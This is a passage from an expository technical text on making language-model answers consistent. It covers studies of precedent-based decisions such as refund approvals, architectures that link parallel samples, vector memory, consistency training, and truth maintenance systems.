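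In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied whether refusing to answer, stating falsehoods and deferring to the user's opinion persist through a conversation. For each behaviour, they estimated the probability that it appears again if it appeared in the previous turn, and the probability that it stays absent if it was absent in the previous turn. The two probabilities add up to 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. On average across three open models, they added up to 1.31. Refusals persisted most, with a sum of almost 1.6, and false statements least, at about 1.1. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the sums ranged from 0.99 to 1.40 on the behaviours the researchers could test.

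These sums overstate the influence of history, because Simhi and colleagues placed questions on similar topics next to each other. A model that refuses one dangerous request will probably refuse a similar one next, even if it cannot see the first. The researchers therefore also compared replies to the same question after different histories. In that test, the sums for one Llama model ranged from 1.03 to 1.20. History still had an effect, but the similarity of the questions seems to explain much of the original figure. Shuffling the topics also removed most of the persistence, as would be expected whether it came from history or from the similarity of the questions.

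### Deciding by precedent

So far the earlier answer has been a nuisance, since the right answer did not depend on it. Past decisions can be more useful when written rules are vague. The members of an online forum may agree about which comments to remove without being able to state the rule, and their past decisions then show what they mean. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned this idea into a procedure with three steps:

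1. *Retrieve.* The system finds the 15 past cases most similar to the new one, using an embedding model.
2. *Select.* For each past case, the language model reads the old case, its decision and the new case, and judges whether the old decision applies. Lawyers call a past case that applies "adopted", and one that differs in some critical respect "distinguished".
3. *Decide.* The system derives the new decision from the decisions in the adopted cases.

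The model only judges whether each old case is relevantly like the new one and never makes the final decision directly. Each comparison uses a separate prompt, so the model doesn't see a run of earlier verdicts. These comparisons build the relevant-difference test into the procedure, although the model doesn't have to specify which difference it found.

Chen and Zhang tried the procedure on comments from three Reddit communities, where the decision was to keep or remove each comment, and on social media posts that two groups of people had rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. They compared it with a model that read written guidelines instead of past cases. Precedents raised accuracy, measured as agreement with the group's own decisions, by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points in four of the five groups. In the fifth, the Reddit community AmItheAsshole, where users ask whether they behaved badly, the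 gain was 10.6 points and not statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community tolerates ambiguous posts, which would leave less for precedents to clarify.

They also tested whether precedents need to be binding, but only in a parallel experiment in which people selected the cases. When the selected precedents determined the decision, accuracy rose by 16 to 23 points in the same four groups. When people reviewed the precedents but decided freely, they did no better in those groups than people who used the guidelines. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, with a 20-point gain from free decisions and no clear gain from binding precedents. Chen and Zhang could not test free decisions with language models because the full set of precedents did not fit in the context.

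All the precedents were human decisions, and the procedure treats them as reliable. Following them brings a model closer to a community's judgment because they contain that judgment. A record of the model's own past decisions contains only the model's judgment, so these gains do not show that such a record would make a model more accurate.

### Separating a past decision from its facts

A simpler design places the retrieved cases in the context and lets the model decide. Both the facts of a past case and its recorded decision could then influence the outcome. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed one of these at a time while keeping the new request the same.

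One of their examples uses the refund policy of Steam, an online shop for computer games. In their paraphrase, a customer can get a refund for any reason within 14 days of purchase if they have played for under two hours. Steam reviews requests outside these limits but does not guarantee a refund. It gives no refunds for in-game purchases in other companies' games, or for a game from which it has banned the customer for cheating. In the example, a customer requests a refund for a game they bought nine days ago and have played for three hours. An update has since removed the online co-op mode that the shop page advertised. The playing time is over the limit, so the refund is at Steam's discretion.

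The model also sees three past cases that are near-copies of this request. All three customers complain about the co-op mode, but one wants a refund for in-game currency, one has a ban for cheating, and one bought the game 200 days ago and has played for 120 hours. The person who wrote the cases judged that the policy called for a denial in each. The researchers asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model, to decide the request six times under each condition:

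| What the model saw | Approvals out of six |
|---|---|
| No past cases | 1 |
| Three past cases recorded as denied | 0 |
| The same cases recorded as approved | 6 |
| The same cases with no recorded decision | 0 |

Changing three words in the record reversed the outcome. In explaining an approval, DeepSeek cited "similar past cases" and the reviewers' discretion. But the policy allows no discretion over in-game currency or banned accounts, so two of the three past approvals DeepSeek relied on broke the rules in the same context.

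The main experiment covered 65 requests under paraphrases of nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, Best Buy and the US tax authority. DeepSeek had approved each request in some of four trial runs and denied it in others, so all were close calls. The case author wrote six near-copies of each request, three with facts that called for approval under the policy and three with facts that called for denial. For the Steam request, the near-copies that qualified for approval differed only in playing time, which was between 40 minutes and an hour and a half. The system message contained an instruction to decide by applying the written criteria to the facts.

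The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates in percent. With no past cases, it approved 55.1% of the time.

| Recorded decisions | Past facts call for approval | Past facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| None shown | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| Denied | 5.6 | 28.7 |

The effect of the recorded decisions is the difference between the top and bottom rows, averaged over the two columns:

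$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[(44.1 - 5.6) + (73.6 - 28.7)] = 41.7 \text{ points}.$$

The effect of the facts is the difference between the columns in the middle row, where the model saw no decisions. This is $33.1 - 59.2$, or −26.2 points when calculated from unrounded figures, so the model was *less* likely to approve the new request when the past cases deserved approval. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 32.7 points for the decisions and −21.0 points for the facts. On policies invented for the study, recorded decisions also shifted Claude Haiku 5.5's answers by 30.9 points.

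Presenting the past cases as outside material did not detectably weaken their influence, which was similar whether they appeared in a user message, one of the model's own earlier turns or database search results. Letting DeepSeek reason at length before deciding reduced the effect of the recorded decisions from 55.1 to 37.5 points on the invented policies. Part of this reduction may have occurred because the model became stricter in general, since its approval rate without past cases also fell, from 54% to 25%.

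### Why favourable facts lower approval

Most of the facts effect came from the cases that deserved approval. When a database search returned these cases, approval was 22.3 points lower than when the search returned nothing. Cases that deserved denial raised approval by 6.7 points over the same baseline, but that increase could be chance.

The effect might be a useful correction. A request with three hours of play more clearly exceeds the two-hour limit when it appears next to three customers who played for less than two. If near-copies draw attention to real defects like this, they should lower approval mainly for requests that deserve denial. To check, three people judged 40 of the requests using the policy but not the past cases, then agreed on an answer to each. They approved 19, denied 20 and found one impossible to decide. The facts lowered approval by 24.6 points for the requests they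 approved and 23.3 points for those they denied.

The push therefore appeared even where it led away from the human answer. With so few requests, a difference of more than 20 points between the two groups could have gone undetected, so the comparison doesn't show that the effects are equal.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may notice that a request lacks something the past cases had and count this against it, even if the policy doesn't make it decisive. Or strong past cases may raise the standard, as a good essay can make the next one look weak. Distinguishing between these explanations would require favourable past cases that reveal no gap in the new request, and the experiments included too few of them.

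### Less similar precedents and clearer cases

A model that weighs precedents well should rely more on a close precedent than on a distant one. In a separate run, DeepSeek saw each request with either near-copies of that request or near-copies of another request under the same policy. Recorded decisions on the request's own near-copies moved approval by 42.7 points. Those on the other request's near-copies moved it by 9.0 points, with a 95% interval that reached down to zero. So DeepSeek did not follow every recorded decision in its context.

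Unlike the recorded decisions, the facts of the past cases kept most of their influence when the cases came from another request. Cases that deserved approval then lowered approval by 22.3 points compared with cases that deserved denial, versus 29.0 points when the cases were the request's own. Retrieving less similar cases would thus weaken the influence of the recorded decisions but leave most of the distortion from the facts.

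Recorded decisions also had little effect where the answer was clearer. On 72 cases that were mostly not close calls for DeepSeek, the effect was 4.0 points and just missed the researchers' criterion for a finding. Clarity may not be the reason, because those cases came with another request's precedents, which have little influence even on close calls. Luna's results suggest that clarity isn't the whole reason. Without past cases, Luna decided 45 of the 65 main requests the same way in all six attempts, but recorded decisions on near-copies still moved its approvals of those 45 by 27.2 points.

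Another test used 24 cases, each with one correct answer that took a single step of arithmetic, such as counting the days since a purchase. DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without precedents, 93.8% with correctly decided precedents, and 81.2% with precedents whose decisions the researchers had reversed. These estimates are too uncertain to show how much the recorded decisions matter, but they suggest that past cases can help a model apply a rule, and that wrongly decided ones did little harm where the model could compute the answer.

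### Re-deciding stored cases

Since one wrong record can sway later decisions, a system might check past cases before using them. Yao and colleagues built a store of 468 cases under invented policies and reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions. For each of 34 borderline requests, a keyword search retrieved three cases. A verifier, either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5, then decided each retrieved case from its facts and the policy, without access to the recorded decision. DeepSeek received the verifier's decision in place of the stored one.

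The check missed the goal the researchers had set in advance. With unchecked records, DeepSeek's answers moved 15.7 points toward the wrong decisions. Four versions of the check reduced this shift by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of the 70% goal, and the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no benefit. This measure also counts the verifier's own mistakes against it.

In a further, unplanned analysis, the researchers counted only movement toward the reversed decisions. The table shows this movement in points, compared with DeepSeek's answers when every record was correct. For the last column, the researchers reversed the decisions on the cases that the search ranked highest.

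| What DeepSeek saw | Reversed at random | Reversed among top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Stored decisions, with an instruction to work each one out again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Past cases without decisions | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Past cases with the verifier's decisions | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

The verifier removed most of the movement, and an instruction in the prompt removed much less. In the last row, DeepSeek had no past cases, so no wrong record could have influenced it. The measure still gives 7.8 and 18.6 points there, so it picks up some differences that the reversed decisions did not cause. DeepSeek had also confirmed many of the store's original decisions, which may have made it look like a better verifier than it is.

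Re-deciding a stored case corrects it only if the policy determines the answer and the verifier applies the policy correctly. If the policy leaves the case to discretion, the verifier only replaces the original choice with its own. Suppose a shop approved a borderline refund in March, and in June the verifier denies the same case. A customer who now makes a similar request is judged against a denial that the first customer never received. The check can protect the system from errors in its record, but it can also make new decisions less consistent with what the system actually decided.

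### When following precedent is reasonable

One could defend the models by noting that most of these requests were close calls. When a policy allows more than one answer, an earlier decision is a good reason to choose the same way again. Dworkin's argument for consistency applies here as it did to the two customers with identical claims. A conscientious clerk at Steam might well approve the co-op request after learning that colleagues had approved three like it.

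The defence explains much of the table of approval rates. If the shop refunded someone with 120 hours of play, it has even more reason to refund someone with three. An approval should therefore count for more when the past case was weak, and new requests were approved more often next to weak cases recorded as approved (73.6%) than next to strong ones (44.1%). Likewise, denying a strong case is a better reason to deny a borderline one than denying a weak case is, and the approval rate was lowest (5.6%) next to strong cases recorded as denied. Precedents from another request had a smaller effect, which also fits the defence.

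Respect for precedent can't explain what happened when the records were correct. Approving a refund after 40 minutes of play follows from the two-hour rule and has no bearing on a request made after three hours of play. Denying a refund to a banned customer likewise has no bearing on a customer in good standing. A clerk who distinguished these cases would approve about as often as without them. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of requests without past cases, 44.1% with correctly approved cases and 28.7% with correctly denied ones. A few of the near-copies depended on discretion and might have deserved some weight, but drops of 11 and 26 points are hard to reconcile with the relevant-difference test. Respect for precedent also doesn't explain why the facts had a similar effect without the decisions.

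The defence also depends on who made the past decisions. Reddit's moderators have authority over their communities, and a company can choose to stand by what its staff decided, but an answer record holds decisions that a model sampled. DeepSeek approved each of the 65 requests in some trial runs and denied it in others, so the first decision to enter such a record would depend partly on chance. If later decisions followed it, customers would be treated equally, but the terms would depend on which request came first and what the model happened to sample. That fails the order test, unless the company reviews the first decision and adopts it as policy.

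Courts reduce this problem by giving reasons with their rulings. A later judge can ask whether the reason applies to the new case, and whether it was a good reason in the first place. Neither Chen and Zhang nor Yao and colleagues stored reasons with their precedents. If the approvals in the Steam example had included the reason "the update removed a feature the customer paid for", a model could have seen that this supports the new request but cannot justify a refund for a banned account. It remains to be tested whether models would make that distinction more reliably with reasons than with decisions alone.

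## Building comparison into the network or its training

A model reads an answer record as text, and models often weigh such text badly. Other proposals change the model itself. Some link several answers inside the network while the model produces them. Others carry vectors from one conversation to the next, or train the model to give consistent answers without looking anything up.

### Linking answers to the same prompt

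A language model represents each token as a vector, which it updates layer by layer. In an *attention* layer, the network computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from each token so far in the context. It scores each key against the query, averages the values weighted by those scores, and adds the result to the current token's vector. Tokens in other contexts supply no keys or values, so they cannot affect this update.

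Developers often have a model write several answers to one prompt at once, for instance to take a majority vote. The hardware processes these samples side by side, but each one normally develops without access to the others. Dong, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations*, link them with an extra layer called Bridge. Write $v^{(b)}_t$ for the value vector at position $t$ of sample $b$. The two kinds of layer compute

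$$\text{ordinary attention: } \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_s\, v^{(b)}_s \qquad\qquad \text{Bridge: } \sum_{a} \beta_a\, v^{(a)}_t,$$

where the weights $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_a$ each add up to 1. Ordinary attention stays within sample $b$ and averages over positions, while Bridge stays at position $t$ and averages over samples. When the model chooses the 101st token of one sample, it can therefore draw on the hundredth token of the others. Those vectors also carry information about the preceding 99 tokens, because ordinary attention has already mixed it in. With $c$ for the prompt and $B$ for the number of samples, the probability of the next token changes from

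$$p\big(y^{(b)}_{t+1} \mid c,\, y^{(b)}_{1:t}\big) \quad\text{to}\quad p\big(y^{(b)}_{t+1} \mid c,\, y^{(1)}_{1:t}, \dots, y^{(B)}_{1:t}\big).$$

Bridge lets a sample attend to other samples only if they answer the same prompt and are still being generated alongside it. It could have linked the two runs of Claude 4.7 that disagreed about HTTPS only if they had run at the same time, and it keeps nothing for a later conversation.

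Dong and colleagues tested Bridge on three small reasoning models from DeepSeek. They trained the models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. As a control, they added layers of the same size that did not link the samples. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Original | Reinforcement learning only | Extra layers without links | Bridge |
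|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 25.9 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 31.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 33.6 | 37.8 | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama 8B | 26.6 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 32.5 |

Bridge beat the next best method by one to two points. The gain seems to come from the links themselves. On six of the problem sets, the 7B model with Bridge scored 31.3% when it generated eight samples together and 29.4% when it generated each sample alone, about the same as with reinforcement learning only.

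The researchers also report better "consistency", which they define as how often most or all of the samples for one problem are correct. For the 7B model, the share of competition problems for which every sample was correct rose from 15.0% to 17.8%. This measure combines accuracy with repeat consistency, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would score zero. It does not compare answers to different questions.

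Linked samples are no longer independent, so their agreement could be weaker evidence that they are right. Dong and colleagues found that the samples' text became only slightly more alike, which is some evidence against simple copying. Testing whether a majority vote among linked samples still works is a more direct check.

### Marking which answer a token belongs to

Cesa, Hehn and colleagues (2026) ran that check on a related design in *LaneRoPE*. They call each parallel sample a *lane*. A token in one lane can attend to all earlier tokens in every lane, not just those at its own position, so the network has to distinguish the fiftieth token of lane 1 from the fiftieth token of lane 2.

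Many models encode position by rotating each query and key through angles proportional to the token's place in the text, a method known as RoPE. The score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ then depends on their distance, $i - j$, as well as on their content. LaneRoPE adds a second rotation, proportional to the lane's number. For a query in lane $m$ and a key in lane $n$, the difference between the angles is

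$$\theta\,(i - j) + \omega\,(m - n),$$

where $\theta$ and $\omega$ set how fast the angle grows with position and with lane number. The network uses many such pairs of rates at once. Within one lane, $m = n$, so the second term vanishes and attention works as before.

Opening the lanes without further training lowered the average score of the smaller of two models from 43.5% to 16.0%. Cesa and colleagues therefore trained the models on groups of two to four solutions to the same mathematics problem, making correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. They also trained a version of Bridge this way. The scores below are the percentages of problems on which a majority vote among four answers was correct, averaged over four sets.

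| Model and method | Before training | Trained, lanes kept apart | Two lanes linked | Four lanes linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, LaneRoPE | 52.1 | 63.0 | 63.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen 7B, Bridge | 52.1 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, LaneRoPE | 43.5 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Bridge | 43.5 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 54.1 |

Voting still worked with linked lanes. Of the 12 points that the 7B model gained with LaneRoPE, 10.9 came from training and only 1.1 from linking four lanes. For the smaller model, linking made the vote slightly worse with either method.

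The training may also teach a model to conform. Cesa and colleagues note that the model can more easily lower the probability of a wrong solution when that solution's final answer differs from the others in its group. A model could learn from this to treat disagreement as a sign of error. That is often sensible, but they kept only problems that the original model had answered correctly at most half the time, and on such problems the answer that differs may be correct.

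### Linking different texts

Comparing answers to different questions requires links between different texts. Raaschou-Jensen, Kaya and Elliott (2026), in *BatchParScale*, tested whether a fact in one stream of text can reach another. Their design lets most tokens attend only to their own stream and opens a few *communication positions* to the others. Write $C_p$ for the communication positions in stream $p$. A token at position $t$ of stream $p$ can attend to position $s$ of stream $r$, where $s \le t$, if

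$$p = r \quad\text{or}\quad (t \in C_p \ \text{and}\ s \in C_r).$$

Information from another stream has to enter at a communication position and then spread through ordinary attention. This restriction is meant to save computation. With four streams of 512 tokens, full attention across all streams involves about 4.2 million pairs of positions, while keeping the streams separate involves 1.05 million. Twelve communication positions per stream add only about 2,300 pairs. However, the first implementation was slower than full attention because the attention library handled the irregular pattern poorly. A version that computed within-stream and cross-stream attention separately avoided most of the extra time.

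The links improved text prediction. On simple children's stories, models with BatchParScale had a prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 1.008 to 1.014, compared with 1.023 for ParScale, an earlier method that combines its streams only at the end.

But the links did not carry specific facts reliably between streams. The researchers added them to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, and continued its training on web text. In one test, they put a secret access code in one stream and had the model pick the code from ten options in the others. It was right 9% to 11% of the time, and chance is 10%. In another test, they put two related facts in separate streams and asked a question in a third that required both. For example, one fact was that Aria gave the Cedar project a certain reference code, the other was that Nora should use Aria's code, and the question was which code Nora needed.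 With four options, the model was right 22% to 30% of the time with the links on and 29% to 35% with them off. The original model scored 100% on both tests when all the text was in one context.

The links did help on WikiHop, a set of questions that require several documents, where accuracy was 20% to 27% with them and 6% to 13% without. Tiny models trained directly to find a hidden item also often succeeded across streams. The mechanism can therefore carry facts, but ordinary text prediction did not teach the models to use it reliably.

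One reason may be that the training allowed a shortcut. In some runs, every stream held a copy of the same story with different words blanked out, so a word missing from one stream was often visible at the same position in another. In the runs with eight streams, a few parts of the network directed roughly 85% to 94% of their cross-stream attention to exactly the same position. This works for aligned copies of a text, but it would not help a model find a conflict between the fortieth word of one answer and the two-hundredth word of another.

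None of these three papers measured whether a model's answers to different questions could all be true together. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also lets parallel streams attend to each other, but its streams hold the user's words, the model's reasoning and its reply within a single conversation.

A developer could link the conversations of different users, but each answer would then depend on which other conversations were running at the same time. If unrelated conversations changed the answers, the system would fail the irrelevance test. One user's private details could also influence what another user reads. The links would still not cover conversations that had already ended.

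### Keeping questions apart on purpose

Preventing this kind of exchange can also be useful. Companies often put many questions to a model about one document, such as a contract or a medical record. Glavas, Vedula and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering*, speed this up by placing all the questions in one prompt and having the model write the answers in parallel. They block attention between questions to get the same answers that separate prompts would give.

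Give each token $i$ a position $\text{pos}(i)$, a document number $d(i)$ and a question number $k(i)$. The number 0 marks text that several questions share: general instructions have $d = k = 0$, and a document has $k = 0$. Token $i$ can attend to token $j$ only if

$$\text{pos}(i) \ge \text{pos}(j), \qquad d(j) \in \{d(i), 0\}, \qquad k(j) \in \{k(i), 0\}.$$

The third condition keeps the questions separate. The method also numbers the positions as if each question came directly after the document. In theory, the model then performs the same calculation for each answer as it would if each question had its own prompt.

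Across four sets of questions and six models, 91.3% to 100% of the answers exactly matched those from standard processing. Glavas and colleagues attribute the differences to rounding in computer arithmetic, which can also change an answer when the question stays the same. The method ran at up to seven times the effective speed of standard processing, because the hardware loads the shared document from memory once for many answers.

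They assume the model can answer each question independently, and exclude tasks in which one answer depends on another. For example, the model might be asked when a lease ends and whether the tenant must leave by June. The two answers should be consistent, but the model cannot use one to check the other, so any agreement has to come from the lease and the model's reading of it. Removing the third condition would let the answers influence each other. The damage LaneRoPE did before training suggests that a model would first have to learn to use the extra text.

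### Memory stored as vectors

Links between simultaneous answers don't last after the answers are finished. In *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs*, Jeong (2026) adds a persistent memory to GPT-2, a very small language model from 2019. The memory consists of vectors instead of text. Jeong keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and trains only an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights.

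The memory is a bank of 64 vectors, $P$. At each turn of a conversation, the adapter feeds the bank into the model, for example as extra keys and values that attention treats like earlier tokens. The system then updates the bank. Most of the six versions in the study use the rule

$$P_t = \gamma P_{t-1} + A_t^{\top} V_t, \qquad \gamma = 0.95,$$

where $V_t$ holds new values from the current turn and $A_t$ determines how much of each goes to each memory vector. The bank continues to change in use, although all the weights are now fixed.

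Jeong tested recall on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about what the speakers said earlier. The model received only the current turn, so anything else had to come from the bank. For each question, the score was the improvement in the answer's overlap with the correct one when the memory was present:

$$R = \max(0,\ F_{\text{with memory}} - F_{\text{without}}).$$

At the time lag where the six versions did worst, three averaged 7 to 9 points and the other three averaged almost nothing. With ten times the capacity, all six averaged 8 to 10 points.

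These scores probably overstate how much the memory recalled. The formula counts the answers that memory improves but does not subtract for those it worsens, so even a memory that changed answers at random would have a positive average. One version scored 9 points on questions whose evidence first appeared at least 256 turns earlier. After 256 turns, the update rule has reduced the direct trace of a turn to $0.95^{256}$, or about two millionths, of its original size. Later turns may have repeated the facts, but some of the score could also reflect a general effect on the wording of answers.

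A second measure has a similar problem. Jeong defines it as the gain in knowledge over a model without memory, so the model without memory should score zero, but it scores 5.57. The three better versions scored 7.3 to 9.7, and the others close to zero. The study also used one benchmark and one training run, and it tested recall rather than consistency.

In an answer record, the update rule would make old answers fade with age, regardless of how well supported they were. New answers go into the same vectors, so a person could not easily find where the system stored a particular refund decision. Jeong says users should be able to inspect, edit and delete what a system stores about them, but that is much harder with vectors than with a list of sentences.

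### Training a model to agree with itself

If a model's weights already produced consistent answers, a system would not need to look up earlier ones. Early work on this idea concentrated on paraphrases. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank statements, each worded in several ways. All the models they tested had poor consistency, although it varied widely between kinds of fact. They also proposed a way to improve consistency and reported that it worked. Hagström and colleagues later used a revised version of ParaRel to test retrieval.

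The usual score is the share of pairs of wordings that receive the same answer. With $n$ wordings there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If a model gives one answer to four wordings and a different answer to the fifth, six of the ten pairs agree and the score is 60%. *UniArk* (2024) points out that this score does not measure whether the answers are true, and adds a second score that counts only correct predictions.

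Training can use the same comparison. In a simple version, the developer adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss for two wordings $q$ and $q'$ of one question:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mu\, D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q),\ p_\theta(\cdot \mid q')\big),$$

where $D$ measures how much the two sets of answer probabilities differ and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce $L$. The comparison step takes place only during training, and afterwards the model answers each question alone.

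The first term is essential because, without it, a model could reduce the penalty to zero by giving the same answer to every question. Rewards for agreement carry the same risk. The 2025 study by Capital One and the University of Maryland that measured how rewording changes the retrieved documents also used such rewards, training a model to give similar answers to different wordings of a question. Bridge avoids this risk by rewarding only correct answers, which is possible in mathematics but not for moral advice or discretionary refunds.

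Paraphrases are the easy case because their answers should always match. For logical consistency, the developer has to specify other relations between answers, as in the 2024 method that trains a model on BeliefBank's constraints. Deductive closure training has the model write out what follows from a set of statements, selects the statements most likely to be true together, and trains the model further on them. If the model supplies both the statements and the judgments about them, the method has the same weakness as REFLEX, because one misconception can affect both.

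### Facts from separate training documents

Ordinary training stores related facts in the same weights, which might be enough to join them. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *EpiK-Eval* with 1,800 invented stories. In one, Tom went fishing on Monday, hiking on Wednesday and fishing on Saturday. The researchers trained one copy of each model on whole stories and another on the same stories cut into 6,800 single sentences, each a separate training document with a title such as "Tom's Vacation, Part 1/3". Both copies also received example questions with answers.

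The researchers then asked the model questions, such as how many times Tom went fishing, without showing it the story. The model had to repeat the story from its weights, reason if necessary and give the answer. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly.

All the models did much better when they had learned each story from one document. The difference arose in recall. Models trained on separate sentences reproduced fewer stories correctly and invented more events, but when they did recall a story, they reasoned about it as well as the others. Larger models did better with either kind of training. *EpiK-Eval* concludes that the models mostly don't connect what they learn from separate documents, and attributes this to the training objective, which does not require them to relate one document to another.

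The models had at most about three billion weights, and exact matching is a strict standard, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. But a model can store two facts in the same weights and still keep them nearly as separate as if they were in two conversations. So a developer who wants consistent answers probably has to present related questions together during training, as the penalty above does with two wordings, instead of training on each correct answer alone.

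### Training compared with a record

Training is more likely than a record to pass the transfer test, because new weights affect every question, while a record helps only when retrieval finds something relevant. But testers have to check this on kinds of questions that the training left out, since a model that has become more consistent about capital cities may be no more consistent about refunds. The evidence for linked answers is limited to accuracy. After training on mathematics alone, the 7B model with Bridge improved from 49.6% to 52.7% on a number puzzle and from 43.9% to 45.8% on difficult science questions.

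Which method takes less compute depends on how often the answers have to change. Training takes a lot of compute at first but adds none to each later answer. A record takes little to start, but every answer then requires a search and a longer context. With links between samples, the model has to write several answers to get the benefit of one. The links also add some delay. In timings by Cesa and colleagues, the 7B model took 164 seconds to write eight samples of 4,096 tokens each without links, 173 seconds with LaneRoPE's links between groups of four, and 214 seconds with Bridge's.

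A record is much easier to inspect. A person can check whether a stored answer was in the context when the model gave a later one, although its presence does not prove that it caused the later answer. Researchers can also examine attention between streams, which is how Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues found the shortcut based on position, but they caution that attention weights alone do not establish what influenced the output. Consistency training leaves no separate item to inspect, so a tester can only ask more questions.

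A wrong answer itself is also easier to correct in a record than in the weights. If a shop changes its refund period from 30 days to 14, someone can edit one entry the same day, whereas changing the weights requires retraining the model and then testing for unwanted changes elsewhere. Neither method guarantees that dependent answers will change as well. A system that uses a record still has to find those answers, and the result from *EpiK-Eval* suggests that a retrained model could learn the new period from one document and still give deadlines based on the old one.

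A developer can use both methods for different parts of the problem. Training is a natural way to fix a weakness such as GPT-5.4-mini's poor handling of contrapositives, because rules of logic do not change. Refund periods and past decisions do change, and a system that keeps them in a readable store can update them without altering the model's other answers.

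## Telling an error from a legitimate change of answer

Suppose a clothing shop's assistant tells one customer in March that a jacket is wool and tells another in October that it is cotton. Both answers are in its record. The March answer may have been a mistake, the shop may have switched fabrics over the summer, or the March customer may have been asking about the lining and the October customer about the outer layer. Each explanation calls for a different repair and has different consequences for other answers that relied on "wool".

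| Explanation | Repair | Answers that relied on "wool" |
|---|---|---|
| The March answer was wrong | Withdraw it | Withdraw them too, unless something else supports them |
| The shop switched fabrics | Keep both answers, with dates | Keep them for jackets sold before the switch |
| The customers meant different parts | Keep both, and say which part each describes | Keep those about the lining and recheck the rest |

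If the record holds only the two sentences and their dates, the system cannot determine which repair to make. Keeping the newer answer, from October, isn't safe because that answer could be the mistake.

*Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) proves a similar point about retrieval systems that rank stored items only by their age and their similarity to the question. Two histories can match on both measures but need different rankings, because the items that have since been replaced are different in each. Such a system ranks both histories the same way, so it gets at least one wrong. As with the secret word in Hangman, the system needs information that it never stored.

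### Keeping answers with their justifications

A system can store the justification for each answer. *Truth maintenance systems*, the programs BeliefBank drew on, began doing this in the late 1970s. Jon Doyle, then at MIT, described such a system as a way to record the justifications for a program's beliefs, with procedures for updating them.

Each belief has one or more justifications. In the version that Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* describes, a justification consists of an *in-list* and an *out-list*. It supports its conclusion if the program currently believes everything on the in-list and nothing on the out-list. With $J(b)$ for the justifications of belief $b$, the program believes $b$ if

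$$\exists\,(I, O) \in J(b):\ \text{it believes every } i \in I \text{ and no } o \in O.$$

For example, "the jacket ships today" might have "the jacket is in stock" on its in-list and "the warehouse is closed" on its out-list. The program drops the belief if the warehouse is recorded as closed, and restores it when the closure ends. It also has to ignore circular support, in which two beliefs are justified only by each other. This prevents the error in the earlier example, where an inference about a medicine in a record was used as evidence that the medicine was safe.

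The program does not interpret the meaning of the sentences it stores. According to the Temple University page, it can hold both a sentence and its negation without detecting a conflict, unless someone has added a justification that leads from the pair to a node labeled "contradiction". When the program marks such a node as believed, it can trace the justifications back to the assumptions behind the conflict and withdraw one of them.

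Now suppose the shop's assistant has stored three answers, and the last two rest on the first:

1. The jacket is wool.
2. It must not go in a washing machine.
3. It is unsuitable for vegans.

An employee then checks the label and finds that the jacket has always been cotton.

| Stored answer | Plain list after the correction | Store with justifications |
|---|---|---|
| The jacket is wool | Replaced by "cotton" | Withdrawn, and "cotton" added with the label as its justification |
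| It must not go in a washing machine | Still there | Withdrawn, because its only justification required wool |
| It is unsuitable for vegans | Still there | Withdrawn for the same reason |

With the plain list, the next customer who asks about washing may still get the old advice. A check for contradictions would not catch this, because a cotton jacket can need hand washing and have leather trim. BeliefBank's MaxSAT solver could miss it too, since a constraint such as "if it is wool, don't machine-wash it" no longer applies once the jacket is known to be cotton.

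Justifications also prevent the system from withdrawing too many answers. If the store records that the jacket has leather buttons, the answer about vegans has a second justification and stays, as the correction test requires. After withdrawing the washing advice, the assistant has no stored answer about washing, because the withdrawal doesn't establish that the opposite advice is right. It must work out a new answer from the label.

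A truth maintenance system still depends on what people or models put into it. If the shop had switched fabrics in July, withdrawing "the jacket is wool" would remove correct washing advice for everyone who bought one in spring. The stored sentence would need to specify which jackets it covers. The recorded justifications also have to be the real ones, but a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

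### What the AGM postulates require

Truth maintenance provides a mechanism for changing beliefs. The standard theory of how beliefs *should* change is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's or program's beliefs as a set $K$ that contains all its own logical consequences. Adding a sentence $\alpha$ without removing anything gives the *expansion* $K + \alpha$. *Revision*, written $K * \alpha$, adds $\alpha$ and removes whatever is necessary to avoid a contradiction. Five of the postulates for revision matter most here:

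- *Success:* $\alpha \in K * \alpha$. The revised set contains the new sentence.
- *Consistency:* $K * \alpha$ is consistent if $\alpha$ is.
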